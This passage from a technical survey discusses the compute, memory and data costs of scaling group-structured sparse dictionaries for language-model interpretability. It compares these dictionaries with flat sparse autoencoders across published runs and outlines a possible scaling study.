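A linear encoder computes one dot product for every column. Each dot product takes about 2d operations (d multiplications and almost as many additions), so encoding one activation with G groups of b columns takes about 2dGb operations. Grouping the columns doesn't reduce this, because the gate ranks groups by norm, and a group's norm depends on all b of its coordinates. Squaring and adding the coordinates takes only about two more operations per column.

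Decoding uses only the k selected groups and takes about 2dkb operations. With d = 4,096 and kb = 120 active columns, that is about one million operations, however large the dictionary is.

The table gives estimates for d = 4,096. For comparison, a language model's forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 14 billion operations for a model with 7 billion parameters.

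| Columns | Encoding one token | Training on one token, all steps dense | Weights in encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.27 billion | 1.6 billion | 0.27 billion |
| 1.05 million | 8.6 billion | 52 billion | 8.6 billion |
| 16.8 million | 137 billion | 825 billion | 137 billion |

With 16.8 million columns, encoding an activation takes about ten times as many operations as producing it.

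The training figures are based on six matrix products of the encoder's size: the forward passes of the encoder and decoder, and the gradients for the encoder, the decoder, the codes and the offset. Gao and colleagues wrote kernels (low-level GPU programs) that avoid most of the computation in all of these except the encoder's forward pass. In theory this reduces training compute by up to a factor of six, and in practice the encoder's forward pass then took much of the remaining compute. The same approach should work for groups, and memory access might be more efficient because each selected index leads to b neighboring columns.

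Memory is the other limit. Using the transpose of the decoder as the encoder, as the Grassmannian BSF does, reduces the 137 billion weights to 69 billion. The Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight, which triples the memory needed. With separate encoder and decoder weights stored as 32-bit numbers, training would need about 1.65 terabytes, or at least 21 GPUs with 80 GB each, before counting gradients. Dalili and Mahdavi trained each SASA dictionary on one 80 GB GPU.

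The codes also take up memory before the gate discards most of them. At 16 bits per number, a dictionary with 16.8 million columns would produce 137 GB of codes for a batch of 4,096 tokens. Gao and colleagues found that these codes took up much of their memory. A kernel could avoid storing them all by working through the dictionary in pieces and keeping only the best k groups so far.

### When training costs more than collecting activations

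For small dictionaries, running the language model takes longer than training the dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi found that on Mistral-7B, collecting activations took 25 times as long as training a SASA dictionary of 4,096 groups of eight, or 32,768 columns. The estimates above predict a ratio between 9, if every step of training is dense, and 52, if only encoding is.

Part of this computation is avoidable. SASA uses the activations after eight of Mistral-7B's 32 layers, but the timing covers all 32. Stopping at the eighth layer would reduce the ratio to about six.

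As the dictionary grows, the encoder eventually takes longer than the model's forward pass, because its time grows with the number of columns while the forward pass takes the same time for any dictionary. If SASA's training time grew in proportion to its columns, it would match the full forward pass at about 820,000 columns, or at about 200,000 if the model stopped after eight layers. At 16.8 million columns, training would take about 20 times as long as the full forward pass. These figures are extrapolated from one measurement and exclude the overhead of splitting a dictionary across GPUs. Larger dictionaries also need more training tokens, so total training time grows faster than the time per token.

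With a larger language model, the dictionary can have more columns before encoding takes as much compute as the forward pass, because the model's parameter count grows much faster than d. For a model with 70 billion parameters and d = 8,192, the two would match at about 8.5 million columns, compared with 1.7 million for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Storing activations lets researchers run the forward pass once and train many dictionaries on its output. Fel and colleagues made three passes over stored DINOv3 activations in each of the 288 runs of their sweep, so they could use the same activation up to 864 times. At SASA's ratio, training ten dictionaries would take 35 units of time with stored activations and 260 without. At 16.8 million columns the saving nearly disappears, because encoding takes most of the time and every run has to repeat it.

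At 16 bits per number, an activation from Mistral-7B takes up 8 KB, so storing the activations for the 500 million tokens that SASA was trained on would also require about 4 terabytes.

### What each design adds

By a rough count, applying the Grassmannian BSF's QR correction to the whole dictionary takes as much arithmetic as encoding a handful of activations. With 8,192 activations per batch and one correction every 20 steps, the correction runs once per 163,840 activations, so it adds negligible arithmetic. Even correcting at every step would add little, although GPUs handle many small decompositions inefficiently.

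SASA's nuclear norm covers every group at every step. It depends only on the nonzero singular values of $D_g E_g$, which can be computed from two b × b matrices per group, $D_g^\top D_g$ and $E_g E_g^\top$. Computing the matrices $D_g E_g$ themselves would be impractical, because 4,096 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 entries hold 69 billion numbers in total. Building the small matrices takes about as many operations as encoding 2b activations. With b = 8 and 4,096 tokens per batch, that is 0.4% of the operations used for encoding, or perhaps 1% with gradients. This share doesn't grow with the dictionary, since both operation counts are proportional to G.

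MFA takes more computation because it needs a probability density for every region. Each density takes b + 1 dot products with the activation, one for the centre and one for each of the region's b directions. Shafran and colleagues' largest mixtures have 32,000 regions of rank 10, so they need 352,000 dot products per token. On Llama-3.1-8B, that comes to about 2.9 billion operations per token, or 18% of the model's own forward pass.

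Training an MFA roughly doubles this, because every region gets a gradient from the loss. Sparse kernels can't skip any region without changing the gradient. Most responsibilities are close to zero, so skipping those regions would probably do little harm, but identifying them still requires computing all the densities first.

In a mixture of nonlinear experts such as SMixAE, the encoder computes a hidden layer for every expert before it can rank them. If each expert has h hidden units, this takes at least h/b times as much compute as a linear encoder with the same G and b. An expert that reproduces a linear encoder needs two hidden units per coordinate, so it takes at least twice as much compute.

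Block matching pursuit picks the group that best explains the activation, subtracts that group's contribution, and compares the groups again on what remains, instead of ranking them only once. Block-OMP, the version that Fel and colleagues mention, also refits all the selected codes after each choice. A simple implementation scores the whole dictionary k times, so with k = 20 it takes about 20 times as much computation as a linear encoder. Storing the dot products between all pairs of columns greatly reduces the computation in later rounds, but it requires storing 604 million numbers for 24,576 columns and 281 trillion for 16.8 million columns.

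Encoding can also take a lot of compute when the dictionary consists of single columns. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), running matching pursuit on Pythia-160M, a small language model, took about 20 times as much compute as running a TopK SAE when the dictionary had 4d columns, and 84 times as much at 16d. Training took six to seven times as much. The paper's own sparse-coding method took about 20 times as much compute to run as the TopK SAE at every width.

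The gap can be far larger because each round depends on the one before it, so a GPU can do little of the work in parallel. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that orthogonal matching pursuit was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder of an ordinary dense SAE.

A compromise that takes less computation is to select all the columns at once and then refit their codes. In a small version of the Expander SAE, this reduced the relative error by 0.024 and was 2.6 times slower than the encoder alone. Refitting would also eliminate the error in the four-dimensional example from the first section, where adding group 3 to group 1 raised it to 0.53, because those two groups together span the whole space. With 120 active columns and d = 4,096, refitting takes about 120 million operations, nearly half as many as encoding with 32,768 columns but less than 0.1% as many as encoding with 16.8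 million.

### Selecting groups across devices

When a dictionary is too large for one GPU, each GPU holds some of the groups and can rank only those. The k best groups overall may be on any of the GPUs, so the GPUs have to exchange norms before any of them can decode. Each GPU then decodes its own selected groups, and the GPUs sum the results.

Gao and colleagues faced this problem with flat SAEs, which they split into as many as 512 parts. To reduce communication, they capped the number of candidates each part could submit, using a capacity factor of 2, which usually means twice its even share. They also used batches of 131,072 tokens to spread the overhead. At the largest sizes, a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs.

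Grouping reduces this communication if each group is stored whole on one device, because the device then sends one norm and one index per candidate group instead of b separate scores. If groups were split across devices, the devices would have to combine partial norms for every group in the dictionary before ranking any of them.

However, a capacity limit that suits flat SAEs may be too tight for groups. Suppose eight devices share a dictionary and the selected units fall on them at random. With 120 single columns, if each device can submit at most 30, about one token in 2,000 loses a column. With 20 groups of six, if each device can submit at most five, about one token in four loses a group and all six of its coordinates. A group dictionary would therefore need a looser limit, which would undo some of the saving.

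SASA's batch selection on Mistral-7B would be harder to distribute, because it compares norms across all tokens as well as all groups. A fixed threshold removes the need for this comparison, so each device can determine independently which of its groups are active. The group lasso BSF already has such thresholds during training.

### Routing each activation to part of the dictionary

The most direct way to cut the encoder's cost is to compare each activation with only part of the dictionary. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, divide a flat SAE into N smaller ones, called experts. A router, which is a single N × d matrix with an offset, gives each expert a probability $p_i(x)$. Only the most probable expert processes the activation:

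$$\hat{x} = p_i(x)\,F_i(x - c) + c, \qquad i = \arg\max_j p_j(x),$$

where $F_i$ is a small TopK SAE. Choosing an expert gives the router no gradient, so the output is multiplied by the expert's probability, which does.

A second loss term keeps the router from sending everything to a few experts. It is proportional to $N\sum_i f_i P_i$, where $f_i$ is the share of the batch that goes to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average probability the router assigns to it. This expression equals 1 when the load is even and $N$ when one expert gets everything.

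With n columns in total, encoding takes about 2dn/N operations plus 2dN for the router. Mudide and colleagues trained Switch SAEs on GPT-2 activations from 820 million tokens and compared them with ordinary TopK SAEs in two ways:

- **At equal compute**, each of two, four or eight experts had 24,576 columns, as many as the whole TopK SAE. The Switch SAEs reconstructed better, and more experts helped. In a separate comparison across sizes, they often reached the same error with about a tenth of the compute.
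- **At equal width**, 16 to 128 experts shared 24,576 columns. The Switch SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than TopK but mostly better than ReLU SAEs.

Mudide and colleagues estimate up to a 128-fold reduction in operations at equal width, excluding the router. With 128 experts, the router accounts for a quarter of the remaining operations, so the paper's own formula gives a 96-fold reduction. The formula also assumes that every training step is dense. If both kinds of SAE used sparse kernels, the reduction would shrink to roughly 30-fold at 64 active columns, because each expert has only 192 columns. These figures measure operations rather than time. They expect the largest real speedups on big clusters, with each expert on its own GPU. This arrangement would also remove the need for a global ranking, because a single device would make the whole selection for each activation.

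The loss of quality depends on where the activations come from. The table shows the variance explained by SAEs of equal width with 64 active columns. The Switch SAEs had eight experts.

| Activations | TopK | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 84.6% | 80.3% |
| GPT-2 layer 8, MLP output | 78.2% | 73.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B layer 12, residual stream | 96.1% | 95.5% |

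Duplicated features probably explain much of this loss. However the features are divided among experts, some that occur together end up in different experts, so several experts have to learn copies of the same feature. In the Switch SAEs, 5% to 10% of columns had a near-duplicate with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with almost none in the TopK SAEs. Duplication was less common when more columns were active. The gap in reconstruction narrowed as the dictionaries grew, and Mudide and colleagues think it may become imperceptible at large scale.

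### Could routing work for groups?

Splitting a dictionary of subspaces into experts would save arithmetic in the same way. A dictionary of 16.8 million columns could consist of 512 experts, each the size of SASA's Mistral-7B dictionary. Encoding an activation would then take about 0.27 billion operations, which is 2% of the forward pass of a 7-billion-parameter model, instead of 137 billion. The weights would take up the same amount of memory.

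Group dictionaries assume activations are sums of concepts that can occur in many combinations, but with one expert per activation, all k groups have to come from the same expert. A concept that occurs in every kind of text might therefore need a copy in all 512 experts. With b = 8, those copies would take up 4,096 columns, and each copy would be trained on only a fraction of the concept's examples. The copies would also be harder to find than in a flat SAE, because two groups can span the same subspace without having any similar columns.

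A linear router could also split a single concept. If its offset is zero, the expert with the highest score for x has the lowest score for −x. When one concept dominates the activation, the router therefore sends opposite sides of the concept's circle to different experts, and each expert learns only an arc. Ranking experts by the norm of a short code, as the gate does with groups, would give x and −x the same ranking. This would multiply the router's computation by the length of the code, which is practical with 512 experts.

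Activating several experts at once would reduce the need for copies. Mudide and colleagues left this to future work. Fel and colleagues cite a 2025 design by Xu and others that activates several experts and rescales features to reduce redundancy. If an activation used eight of the 512 experts, encoding would take about 2.2 billion operations, still only about 16% of the forward pass.

*The Router Already Knows* (2026) uses the language model's own router. Some models contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks (eight of 128 in the layer this paper uses). Each network gets its own small dictionary, and the encoder scores only the dictionaries whose networks are running. If the dictionaries are the same size, this cuts the arithmetic of encoding to a sixteenth, without training a separate router. However, the paper's timing measurements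 show that its implementation, which processes the small dictionaries in groups, does not yet make encoding faster.

### Making each comparison cheaper

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that routing still leaves a dense encoder inside every selected expert. Its alternative, KronSAE, gives the encoder a product structure, computing short lists of scores and combining them in pairs. For example, lists of four and eight scores take 12 dot products and produce 32 combined scores. Those 32 scores can't vary independently, which would be a problem for coordinates within a group, since they are supposed to vary freely. A group dictionary could use the combined scores only to choose k groups, then compute full codes for those groups.

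In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, each column uses only a few of the activation's coordinates, seven in the smallest version mentioned above. At d = 4,096, using seven coordinates would take nearly 600 times fewer multiplications per column than a dense encoder, although GPUs read scattered numbers less efficiently than contiguous blocks. All b columns in a group would have to use the same coordinates. Otherwise, rotating the group's axes would produce columns that break the sparsity pattern, and the choice of axes would affect what the group can represent.

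## Published runs beside those of flat autoencoders

None of the structured dictionaries published by early December 2026 is large enough to need the sparse or routed encoders described above. The largest have a few hundred thousand columns, while flat SAEs passed ten million in 2024.

### Flat runs

Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens. Anthropic's 2024 dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet was wider, but most of its columns were dead.

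The large releases since then cover more layers and models instead of adding width. *Gemma Scope* (2024), from Google DeepMind, contains more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with up to a million columns at four layers of each. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides two SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, for a total of 544 SAEs and about 37 million columns. Small projects can train fairly wide SAEs too. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) uses SAEs with 131,072 columns, each trained on a single GPU.

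| Source | Models | Columns per SAE | Training data, hardware or scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion tokens |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 12 million columns alive |
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2, up to 27B | over 30 million across all SAEs | 4 to 16 billion tokens each; over 20% of GPT-3's training compute in total |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | up to 1 million | every layer, at three sites per layer |
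| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, up to 35B | 32,768 to 131,072 | all 272 layers |
| *Your LLM, Your Style* | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 131,072 | 500 million tokens; one H200 |

Flat SAEs also exist for much larger models. Goodfire's *Under the hood of a reasoning model* describes two for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

### Structured runs

Two BSFs for the language model Qwen3-8B appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, weeks after the BSF paper. *bsf_070926* (asher577, 2026) has 4,096 groups of 64 dimensions. A follow-up, *bsf_071226* (2026), has half as many groups.

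| Design | Model | Groups × b | Columns | Training data and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | GPT-2 Small | 4,096 × 6 | 24,576 (12,288 to 49,152 in the sweep) | 300 million tokens; one A100 |
| SASA | Mistral-7B | 4,096 × 8 | 32,768 | 500 million tokens; one A100 |
| BSF, asher577 | Qwen3-8B | 4,096 × 64 | 262,144 | about 100 million tokens |
| BSF, *bsf_071226* | Qwen3-8B | 2,048 × 64 | 131,072 | about 100 million tokens |
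| BSF, Fel and colleagues | DINOv3 | up to 32,768 groups | at most 160,000 | three passes over stored activations |
| BSF, Jerpelea and Ananthram | DINOv3, CLIP | b = 3 | 16,384 | – |
| BSF, Tao and colleagues | driving world models | 1,024 × 4 | 4,096 | 800 scenes |
| MFA, Shafran and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B | 32,000 × 10 | 320,000, plus 32,000 centres | 100 million tokens |

Fel and colleagues also trained BSFs on the image generator SDXL. SMixAE is missing from the table because they tested it on 300,000 artificial activations, which doesn't show how it scales.

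The GPT-4 dictionary has about 500 times as many columns as SASA's dictionary for Mistral-7B and trained on 80 times as many tokens. MFA comes closest to the GPT-4 dictionary in the number of stored vectors, but describes each activation with essentially one region.

Column counts overstate the size of the first Qwen3-8B dictionary. Only 362 of its 4,096 groups were alive, and those hold 23,168 columns, slightly fewer than SASA's main GPT-2 dictionary has in total. About eight groups were always on and carried half the energy. These results are consistent with two risks discussed earlier, that large groups are sensitive to a weak start and that a long average activation can cause the same groups to be selected on every input. The model card reports no test of either explanation. Only one group died in the 8,192-group dictionary that Jerpelea and Ananthram trained on paired activations from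 DINOv3 and CLIP.

The follow-up adds a learned bias to each group's norm before ranking. During training, a controller raises the bias of groups that fire on fewer than one token in 10,000 and lowers it for groups that fire on more than half. This kept 1,927 of 2,048 groups alive, but about 1,700 of them fire at roughly the controller's minimum rate of one token in 10,000. Together they fill, on average, about 0.17 of the 16 places available on each token, so more than 80% of the groups account for about 1% of the selections.

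This dictionary explained 84.8% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for a flat SAE with about 65,000 columns. But the flat SAE had 80 active columns, while the BSF had 16 active groups of 64 coordinates each, or 1,024 active coordinates, a quarter of the activation's 4,096 dimensions.

### SASA against flat SAEs on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi ran a much better controlled comparison. They trained SASA and three kinds of flat SAE on the same 300 million tokens, with 24,576 columns, 120 of them active. BatchTopK is TopK with selection across a batch. All results are percentages, and most are averages over three training seeds.

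| Measure | SASA | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE score (higher is better) | 98.7 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| First-letter absorption, mean (lower is better) | 11.3 | 21.7 | 25.3 | 37.5 |
| First-letter absorption, full (lower) | 8.7 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 35.0 |
| Family absorption, mean (lower) | 23.9 | 52.7 | 55.2 | 46.4 |
| Family absorption, full (lower) | 10.9 | 25.0 | 29.6 | 25.2 |
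| Member prediction (higher) | 86.2 | at most 68.9 | 68.9 | at most 68.9 |
| Automated interpretability (higher) | 83.2 | 86.3 | 87.7 | 88.4 |

SASA's reconstructions harm next-token prediction three to four times as much as those of the flat SAEs, even though the CE scores, which measure that prediction, are close. SASA loses 1.3% of the scale, and the flat SAEs lose 0.3% to 0.4%.

Full absorption, unlike mean absorption, counts only cases where all of a feature's main units are inactive and another unit accounts for at least 40% of the feature. SASA's advantage in full first-letter absorption is fairly robust, since it had the lowest score in eight of nine combinations of width and sparsity, but it had the lowest mean first-letter absorption in only four. BatchTopK did better than SASA on both measures with 24,576 columns and 60 active.

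In the member prediction test, a classifier has to name the weekday from one SASA group or up to six flat columns. The test puts tiled dictionaries at a disadvantage because a unit qualifies only if it fires on at least half of the family's examples. A column that responds only to Monday would fail this rule even though it identifies Monday perfectly, so the test excludes the columns that a tiled dictionary would use to distinguish members. The results show that one SASA group can both detect the family and identify the member, but not that the flat SAEs lack the information. Raising the limit from six columns to 24 narrowed the gap to 94.8% for SASA against 86.7% for the flat SAEs.

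In automated interpretability, a language model reads examples that activate a unit, writes a description, and uses it to predict which other texts activate the unit. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group holding several related values is harder to describe in one sentence. The test uses only the norm of a group's contribution, so meaningful positions inside the group don't improve its score.

One intervention removed the month group's subspace from Mistral-7B's activations, and another added a vector from that subspace. Adding the vector raised the probability of a month name from 5.6% to 78.7%, whereas control vectors of the same length raised it to at most 8.3%. This is evidence that the group affects the model's predictions, but the table of interventions has no flat SAE for comparison, so it doesn't show that grouping steers better than a flat SAE would.

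The comparison with a published Mistral-7B SAE is weaker because that SAE had 285 active columns and SASA had 80. SASA had a mean first-letter absorption of 25.9%, against 66.1% for the published SAE, and a full absorption of 4.4%, against 17.0%. The difference in sparsity could explain part of the gap, since BatchTopK's mean absorption on GPT-2 rose from 9.1% to 32.4% as the number of active columns went from 60 to 240.

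### Normalization and warm-up

The matched runs still differ in two ways besides grouping. SASA received layer-normalized inputs, in which each activation's coordinates have a mean of zero and a fixed variance, while the flat SAEs received raw activations. Under squared error, an activation ten times as long as another counts a hundred times as much at the same relative error. This can matter in practice. When training its SAEs, the Qwen team removed activations of extreme length, which it found mostly at the first token of a text.

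SASA's learning rate also rose gradually over the first 1,000 of about 73,000 steps, while the flat SAEs started at the full rate. This difference could affect how many columns die early. All four designs used the same full rate, which may suit some better than others.

The group-size experiments are a partial check, because they change b while keeping the rest of SASA's setup. At 12,288 columns and 120 active, SASA with b = 2 had a family absorption of 51.4%, about the same as the flat SAEs at 49.7% to 52.2%. With b = 6 it was 25.5%, so normalization and warm-up alone can't explain the low score. But SASA with b = 2 did better than the flat SAEs at 30 and 60 active columns and worse at 240. A run with b = 1 and SASA's other settings would settle the question, and so would flat SAEs with normalized inputs.

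### A lead that shrinks with width

Dalili and Mahdavi's sweep over three widths comes closest to a scaling experiment for groups on a language model. The table gives mean family absorption for SASA with b = 6, followed by that of the best flat SAE in the same setting.

| Active columns | 12,288 columns | 24,576 columns | 49,152 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.5% / 43.4% | 5.5% / 32.0% | 13.7% / 29.1% |
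| 120 | 25.5% / 49.7% | 23.9% / 46.4% | 31.5% / 49.6% |
| 240 | 36.6% / 59.1% | 45.7% / 54.3% | 58.1% / 58.6% |

SASA is ahead in all nine settings, but its lead shrinks at every sparsity level as the dictionary grows. At 240 active columns, the lead falls from 22.5 percentage points to 0.5. Several of these scores vary by five points or more between seeds, so individual cells are unreliable, but the trend is more credible because it appears in all three rows.

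One possible cause is insufficient data. The number of groups rose from 2,048 to 8,192 while the number of tokens stayed at 300 million, so the average group had a quarter as many examples. The other is that wide group dictionaries spread a concept over several groups even with enough data. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that giving groups enough capacity for a concept does not ensure that training puts the concept in a single group.

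Jerpelea and Ananthram observed such splitting directly on artificial data. Their Grassmannian BSF recovered 77% of each feature's variance on average, well below the 93% to 97% that Fel and colleagues reported on very similar data. Nobody has explained the difference. Features that split almost always did so between two groups, which held nearly perpendicular parts of the feature. Splitting occurred in dictionaries with 128, 256 and 512 groups, so on these data it doesn't depend on having spare groups. On ImageNet, Jerpelea and Ananthram had to remove quite a few groups at once before most features responded.

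### What counts as an equal budget

Dalili and Mahdavi gave every design the same number of columns, active coordinates and training tokens. Tao and colleagues also matched the columns, but they let each method select 64 units, so a flat SAE had 64 active coordinates and a BSF with b = 4 (four coordinates per unit) had 256. Matching units helps grouped designs with reconstruction, whereas matching coordinates helps flat SAEs.

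A flat SAE of the same width as SASA's main GPT-2 dictionary could have 20 active columns if matched on active units, or 120 if matched on active coordinates. Matching on total bits gives a number in between. The SASA dictionary needs 179 bits to specify which 20 groups are active, plus the bits for their 120 coordinates. With the same total, the flat SAE could have about 32 active columns at two bits per coordinate, or about 46 at four.

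The results at 12,288 columns show how much this matters:

| | SASA, 120 active | TopK, 30 active | Matryoshka, 30 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE score | 98.5% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Family absorption | 25.5% | 46.8% | 26.5% |
| Member prediction, up to six columns | 78.2% | 51.6% | 52.7% |

A flat SAE with a quarter as many active coordinates reconstructed slightly better than SASA. It also needs fewer bits if each coordinate takes more than about 1.6 bits. In family absorption, SASA keeps its advantage over TopK with this smaller budget but not over Matryoshka, whose score varied widely between seeds. SASA's advantage in member prediction grows, but the eligibility rule also lowers flat SAEs' scores most on this measure. Raising the limit from six columns to 24 didn't change TopK's score, presumably because fewer than seven columns per family qualified.

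Dictionaries with the same number of columns may still take different amounts of computation to train, because each design may need a different number of tokens to converge. The relevant budget might be hours of training for a researcher with one GPU, or the number of units that explain a concept for someone who has to read the dictionary.

### Grouping flat columns after training

Researchers can find groups without training a group dictionary by looking for columns that belong together in a published flat SAE. Bhalla and colleagues did this on Llama-3.1-8B with an Ising model, which assigns each pair of on-or-off units a number for how strongly they tend to fire together or exclude each other. The model separates direct links between two columns from links that run through a third.

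This approach avoids several of the problems that come with training groups. A group can have any size, and a column can belong to more than one. Regrouping doesn't change the reconstruction, and a failed attempt doesn't require retraining the dictionary. The approach can also start from SAEs with a million columns, such as those for Gemma 3.

Jerpelea and Ananthram compared their BSF with a flat SAE on artificial data. They gave the SAE the same number of parameters and tried two ways of grouping its columns by firing statistics. One used partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two columns after accounting for the others. The table gives the average share of each feature's variance that the best unit recovered.

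| Method | Features occur independently | Features occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Flat SAE, single columns | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Flat SAE, grouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Flat SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping the flat SAE's columns after training recovered most of what the SAE seemed to have lost. Grouping worked less well when different features tended to occur together, because their columns then fired together and could be mistaken for parts of one concept. Partial correlation did much better than ValuePCA in this case, but its gap to the BSF still widened from 0.12 to 0.18.

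Real networks may be harder. Jerpelea and Ananthram earlier tried column correlations and an Ising-style analysis on SAEs for vision models "without great success". The extra computation also grows quickly with width, since an SAE with 131,072 columns has 8.6 billion pairs and one with a million has about 500 billion. A practical method could skip the pairs that never fire together, which are most of them, or start from the columns that respond to a known concept.

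Regrouping also can't restore what the SAE failed to learn. In SASA's synthetic test, the TopK SAE with too few active columns missed variance that no grouping of its columns would recover. Where a flat SAE does reconstruct a concept well, regrouping is a serious alternative to training a group dictionary, but neither SASA's comparison on GPT-2 nor the BSF experiments on DINOv3 compare the two approaches.

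### Why structured runs are smaller

McDougall and colleagues write that they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" than about circuits and practical uses. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that the team has deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs. Both statements concern SAE research in general and don't mention groups. Engels, Riggs and Brinkmann had a more specific reason to stop, since their results on group SAEs were mostly negative.

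McDougall and colleagues call comprehensive suites of SAEs costly to train, and Dalili and Mahdavi emphasize the time it takes to collect activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports that useful SAEs for smaller models need only tens of millions of tokens, but that larger models need more because they encode more concepts and finer distinctions.

Limited compute can explain why nobody has trained a grouped dictionary with 16 million columns, but it doesn't explain stopping at 32,768. Running Mistral-7B on 500 million tokens takes roughly 16 hours on an A100 at 40% of its peak speed. At the ratio Dalili and Mahdavi measured, training SASA adds less than an hour. A dictionary four times as wide would need about 17 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer averages, which fits easily on the same GPU. *Your LLM, Your Style* trained flat SAEs of that width on the same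 number of tokens.

Recency explains this better, though probably not completely. Fel and colleagues published the BSFs in June 2026. Flat SAEs grew quickly once a large laboratory took an interest. Anthropic went from training them on a one-layer model in October 2023 to training them on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. A similar effort on groups would have had only about six months so far.

A shortage of known multidimensional features probably also holds the field back. SASA's family tests cover ten families, and its causal tests cover two. If each family needs one group, the family tests examine ten of 4,096 groups. With a million groups, the same tests would leave almost all of the dictionary unexamined, and reconstruction would give no reason to choose groups over a flat SAE. McDougall and colleagues point out that even flat SAEs have no agreed measure of quality.

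Flat SAEs may also keep improving with size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained them on two text-embedding models at widths from 512 to 131,072. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 columns had matches at all five larger widths. The paper argues that networks build their representations from a fixed set of one-dimensional features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them. If so, there would be much less reason to use groups. But these matches don't rule out circles and other manifolds, because a column that covers a commonly occurring part of a manifold can also recur across widths.

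### What a scaling study would need

Peng and colleagues' experiment is a useful model because it covers nine widths. Some broad features became harder to find as the SAE grew, then returned at larger widths. On three hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and species), recovery at every level was best at about 65,000 or 131,000 columns. SASA's sweep stopped at 49,152 columns, which may be in the range where flat SAEs do worst on families. A comparison at larger widths could therefore favor groups less.

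A study on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model could use these settings:

| Setting | Values | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Columns | 16,384, 65,536, 262,144 and 1,048,576 | to follow trends well past the existing runs |
| Group size b | 1, 2, 4 and 8 | to separate the effect of grouping from other training choices |
| Sparsity | equal active coordinates, and equal bits | to check whether the result depends on the budget |
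| Training tokens | the same for all widths, and more for wider dictionaries | to separate too little data from a limit of the design |
| Seeds | at least three | to measure how stable the groups are |

The runs with b = 1 should have the same normalization, warm-up and auxiliary loss as the others. An ordinary TopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with its own tuned learning rate, would guard against a weak baseline. The study should also regroup the flat SAEs' columns and score the resulting groups the same way as the trained groups.

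Results for individual seeds matter because an average can hide unstable groups. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's ten runs on the same artificial data, a single group captured each feature in at least one run, but many of the curved features were split or were not recovered in other runs. A study could also include their remedy, which skips a group if its subspace overlaps with one already selected for that input. On data whose features occur together, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

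With a billion tokens per run, one sparsity setting and three seeds, the 48 runs would take roughly 1,800 A100 hours without sparse kernels. Collecting the activations once would add about 31 hours and fill 8 TB of storage. The widest dictionaries would need at least two GPUs.

Increasing the number of tokens with width takes far more compute. Under the earlier frequency law with α = 0.5, 64 times as many groups need 512 times as many tokens. If the narrowest runs use 100 million tokens, the widest would each need 51 billion, slightly more than the GPT-4 dictionary was trained on. Those 12 runs alone would take about 71,000 A100 hours, although sparse kernels could reduce this several-fold.

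Reports of these runs should first give the number of live groups, how often each fires, and how much of the reconstruction each supplies. The load-balanced Qwen3-8B dictionary shows why the number of live groups isn't enough by itself. Its automated interpretability score was 0.81 when every group counted equally and 0.67 when groups were weighted by use. McDougall and colleagues found a similar effect in flat SAEs, where columns that fire less often tend to be easier to describe. Adding rare units that contribute little could therefore raise a dictionary's unweighted average score.

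For each known concept, the study should report how many groups the concept occupies and how much of it the best group recovers. Both measures should use subspaces and contributions so that the choice of axes doesn't affect the score. The study needs far more than ten families of concepts. Jerpelea and Ananthram rendered images that varied in color, position, orientation, frequency and shape, and found groups dedicated to each property. For language models, researchers could vary dates, ages, prices or distances in sentence templates, and could produce hundreds of these templates before training begins.
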